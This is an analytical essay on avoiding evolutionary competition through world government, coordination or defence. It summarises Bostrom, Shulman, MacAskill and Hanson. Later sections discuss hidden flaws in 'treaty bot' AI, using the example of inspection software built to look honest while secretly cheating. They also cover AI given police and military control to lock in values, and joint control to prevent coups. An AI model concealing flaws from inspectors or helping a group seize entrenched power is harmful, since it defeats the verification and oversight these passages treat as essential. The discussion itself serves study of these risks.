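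The term "singleton" covers more than world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) includes a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that works almost unnoticed, and a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another. This breadth makes Bostrom's conclusion less alarming than it sounds, but also partly true by definition, since almost any arrangement that reliably coordinates the whole world would count as a singleton.

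His argument also assumes that a faster-growing rival can take what a slower one has or needs. If defence is easy, a slow-growing country can keep its way of life without any agreement.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi therefore allows for three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent states, or a strong defensive advantage.

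A world government could forbid practices that hardly anyone wants but that give a competitive advantage. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though the growth of human societies from small bands to superpowers might suggest that a world state comes next. Today's global bodies also lack the power to compel states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civil nuclear power from a country it believes is seeking weapons, but it can't make the country stop. Assadi adds that a world government might come from an unexpected source. In the year 600, someone wondering which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with Byzantium and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

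States can also coordinate without a common ruler, as the fishers of Alanya did with their rota. Assadi's international example is the successful campaign to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace CFCs fairly cheaply. A country that gave up a decisive military or economic advantage would lose much more if others cheated.

A defensive advantage removes the need for coordination. Before ships could reach them, the foragers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers displaced foragers on the continents. Space may eventually offer similar protection, because the expansion of the universe will cut off groups of galaxies from one another over tens of billions of years. Until then, settlers might have to compete hard and postpone pursuing what they value, and Assadi is unsure they would be willing to wait.

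### How likely is an evolutionary future?

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three protections, its probability can't be lower than the chance that all three are absent. Assadi calculates this chance by multiplying three numbers: the chance that there is no world government, the chance that there is no strong coordination given that there is no world government, and the chance that there is no strong defensive advantage given that the other two are absent. He gives no figures of his own, but these examples show how the method works:

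| No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | All three absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

To dismiss the possibility, someone has to be nearly certain of one protection or quite confident of each. The figures assume that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, the 25% in the second row falls to about 22%.

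Assadi finds it hard to see how the world could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of the three, but he offers the lower bound only to people who agree. One reason to doubt his view is that competition might push in a direction that most people like, as it may have done when countries with educated citizens became stronger. Another is that several weak limits might be enough together, even if none counts as strong coordination.

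The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction, because a world government might fail to restrain competition or choose not to. Suppose an evolutionary future has a 60% chance when all three protections are absent and a 10% chance when at least one is present. With the figures in the second row, the overall chance is 0.245 × 0.6 + 0.755 × 0.1, or about 22%. Relaxing the assumption in both directions therefore makes little difference in this example, although the result is now an estimate rather than a lower bound.

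Time matters more, because even a world government that lasted a million years would, as Assadi points out, cover only a small part of the time the Earth will support life. If a limit on competition has a 1% chance of failing in each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For a limit to be permanent, its risk of failure would have to keep falling.

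### What would limits on copying involve?

Copying digital minds is the clearest case in which a limit might be necessary. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain why a universal income would not work without one. Suppose that a country of 10 million people pays each person $20,000 a year, or $200 billion in total. It then extends the payment to 10,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After a year there are 41 million digital minds, and an equal share of the same budget is about $3,900 for each person and digital mind. After two years there are 168 billion, and each share is $1.19. Continuing to pay everyone $20,000 would then take more than $3,000 trillion a year, many times world output.

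Paying according to need wouldn't solve the problem either. Digital minds would probably cost much less to support than people, so the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. A government that tried to do the most good with each dollar would then give nearly all of its money to digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several possible limits:

- Anyone who creates a new mind could have to deposit enough money to support it first.
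- A government could issue a fixed number of permits for new minds.
- People who copy themselves could have to share their vote with their copies, so that someone with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

If running a mind costs $1,000 a year and savings earn 4%, a deposit of $25,000 would support it indefinitely. If regulators required that deposit for each new mind, someone with $1 million could create 40, and the number of minds could grow only as fast as the savings that support them. But if the new minds competed for electricity and drove up its price, the old deposits would no longer be enough, so regulators might have to require permits as well.

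Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits are fair by asking whether we would accept them for humans in the same position. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict it. The comparison supports limits on creating new minds, but it does not justify neglecting existing ones.

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times everything the world produces today. The harder problem is how humans could keep their share when digital minds vastly outnumber them. One answer is to create mostly minds that want to respect the arrangement, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences in any case. But in a later paper, *Propositions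 Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that consent isn't a reliable protection when someone has engineered it.

Enforcers would have to inspect private computers, because anyone with enough hardware could create minds in secret. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report only whether it had found a crime and then erase its memory of everything else. Some owners might still hide their activities with encryption.

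A limit in one country would also give an advantage to countries without one, since they could add workers much faster. The argument for worldwide rules is most convincing here, but the rules might not need a world government. Making advanced chips depends on suppliers in several countries, so those suppliers could perhaps refuse to sell to anyone who broke the rules, at least until others learned to make the chips themselves.

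### Could AI help countries keep agreements?

States sometimes fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Assadi draws on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, which explains how this can happen even when everyone is rational. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 and a war would cost each 10. If both believe the first country has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects 50 from a war and the second expects 30. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

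But suppose the second country wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of winning. It then demands at least 60, the first demands at least 50, and no division can satisfy both. The first country could correct the mistake by revealing its military plans, but this might destroy its advantage. The countries may also fail to agree even when they have the same information, because the first could use the territory it gains to become stronger and then demand the rest.

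Technology might help with both problems. New cryptographic methods can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and better lie detectors could show whether a leader intends to fight. States could also put down a deposit that they lose if they break an agreement. If cheating would gain a country $5 billion and inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it, a deposit of $20 billion makes cheating unprofitable, because the expected loss is $6 billion. Someone outside the country's control would have to hold the money.

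A more ambitious idea is a "treaty bot", an AI system that rival states build to enforce an agreement between them. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways the states could come to trust it. The states could build it together, but this fails if one can hide a flaw from the other. The less skilled state could instead build it and let the more skilled one inspect it, but then the builder may not be able to make one that works.

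Hidden flaws are a serious possibility. A programming competition in 2015 asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest but secretly cheated. As Assadi recounts, the winning program changed how much data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Large AI models are even harder to check than ordinary software, because nobody can tell what they will do just by reading their code. For this reason, Assadi isn't convinced that advanced AI systems will easily trust one another.

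Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers a more hopeful argument, suggesting that superintelligent AI could make contracts almost impossible to break and search for deals that no human negotiator would have time to find. For example, one group might care mostly about the Milky Way, and another about having as many galaxies as possible. If the first kept the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies, both could get nearly everything they wanted.

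The same abilities could do a lot of damage. Someone who can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and might extort resources by threatening to create suffering that the other side wants to prevent. Bostrom and Shulman add that companies could use better enforcement to form cartels, and dictators could use it to keep their officials loyal. They expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, because hard bargaining can fail even when everyone understands the situation perfectly.

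### Institutions that could last indefinitely

If states did reach an agreement, AI might also help it last for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant country or alliance could use artificial general intelligence to preserve a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, then give that system control over the police and armed forces. It would store copies in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, it would periodically restart the original to check that they still served the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

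Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, without a world government, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

MacAskill also thinks that many of the usual causes of change could disappear. Leaders might live indefinitely, and they could choose the values of the minds that replaced them. New technology would stop upsetting the balance of power once little was left to invent. Conquest would also end if there were no outside rivals, or if nobody could overcome the existing defences.

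A government wouldn't need all these advantages at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a government had a 99% chance of getting through each stage, it would have a 90% chance of completing ten stages, which would take 10,230 years. If it instead had a 1% risk of collapse every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in 29,000.

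MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century, and that some people will then try to exert it. Their success would depend partly on AI keeping the goals its makers gave it, and Hanson doubts that it would. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias post about an earlier book by MacAskill, he notes that firms, cities and nations can last much longer than people, but their values often change greatly. He adds that software can last forever, but it also changes and tends to decay.

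Restarting the original AI system partly answers Hanson, since nobody could bring back the founders of a city. But the original would have to judge situations that its makers never imagined, and it might apply old rules badly or disagree with later versions for good reasons. A very reliable guardian would also preserve any serious mistake in the constitution.

### What if the authority is bad?

When one country adopts a terrible system, the existence of other countries limits the damage. Bostrom notes that the country's people can emigrate or demand reforms after seeing better societies abroad, that new ideas and technology may reach it from outside, and that stronger rivals may eventually overtake or invade it. None of this would help the victims of a bad singleton. A singleton could preserve many different societies to reduce the danger, but a bad one would have little reason to do so.

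Competition can do good even when it wastes resources, because it removes some failures. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a global totalitarian state might be more stable than earlier ones because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders could simply avoid all change. Such a state would face no competitive pressure, yet its people might still have no surplus to spend as they liked.

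Much depends on who gains power. MacAskill expects that people who fight their way to the top of a global dictatorship are more likely than average to be cruel and manipulative. Also, nobody could make them defend their moral views in open debate.

Hanson's objection applies even to a world government that starts with good intentions. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, he argues that systems without enough competition tend to decay. Changes to large software systems gradually tie their parts together, until any further change becomes so difficult that programmers start over. Laws become more complicated in a similar way. Industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires have repeatedly risen and fallen. Hanson later added a 2023 study of hundreds of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of a state ending rose for roughly two centuries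 after its founding and then levelled off.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how a world government would age. Outsiders helped bring down many old states, and a world government would have none. Hanson also cites research finding that old firms are no more likely to fail than young ones, although they grow more slowly. Slow growth is a serious weakness for a firm with rivals but would be a much smaller one for a singleton. A limit on competition also needn't end all competition. Fishermen with catch quotas no longer race one another to the fish, but they can still compete to catch their share more cheaply.

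Hanson thinks a world government using today's political methods probably wouldn't last long. One reason, given on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that it would be likely to promise more than it could deliver. He is more worried about a competent one. He invented "futarchy", a system in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He warns in *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, that a world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals while its population comfortably shrank toward extinction.

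His broader concern is that cultures can acquire harmful habits, which competition with other cultures would normally correct. The Overcoming Bias post *Dangers of Competent Governance* argues that a stronger government could weaken this correction, but could also reverse the damage itself if people gave it the right goals. This will only partly persuade people who agree with Bostrom, since competition may correct some of the habits they most want to keep.

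Even a successful world authority might not be safe forever. Hanson expects it would meet alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. If they had spent everything on growth and the authority hadn't, it could be in the same position as the country that taxed its pure competitors. A strong defensive advantage would protect the authority, but would also have protected separate countries without one.

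### Could the limit be temporary?

If defence becomes much easier once settlers own distant star systems, countries may need to limit competition only until they have agreed how to divide those systems. Forethought estimates that the energy the Sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. The critical period might therefore be short. Without an agreement, whoever was strongest could claim nearly everything and keep it indefinitely. Auctioning the star systems would favour whoever was richest.

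An authority that only supervised this division would need far less power than one that had to manage competition forever, and it could close once the division was complete. But its officials might not want to leave, and a body strong enough to stop every country from grabbing territory might also be strong enough to stay in power. MacAskill's escape velocity begins with this kind of short, secure period in power.

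Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly control any AI systems with military or police powers, so that no one group can use them to seize power. Rival states could run a temporary authority in the same way. Joint control would make a coup by any one state harder, though the states could still agree to stay in power.
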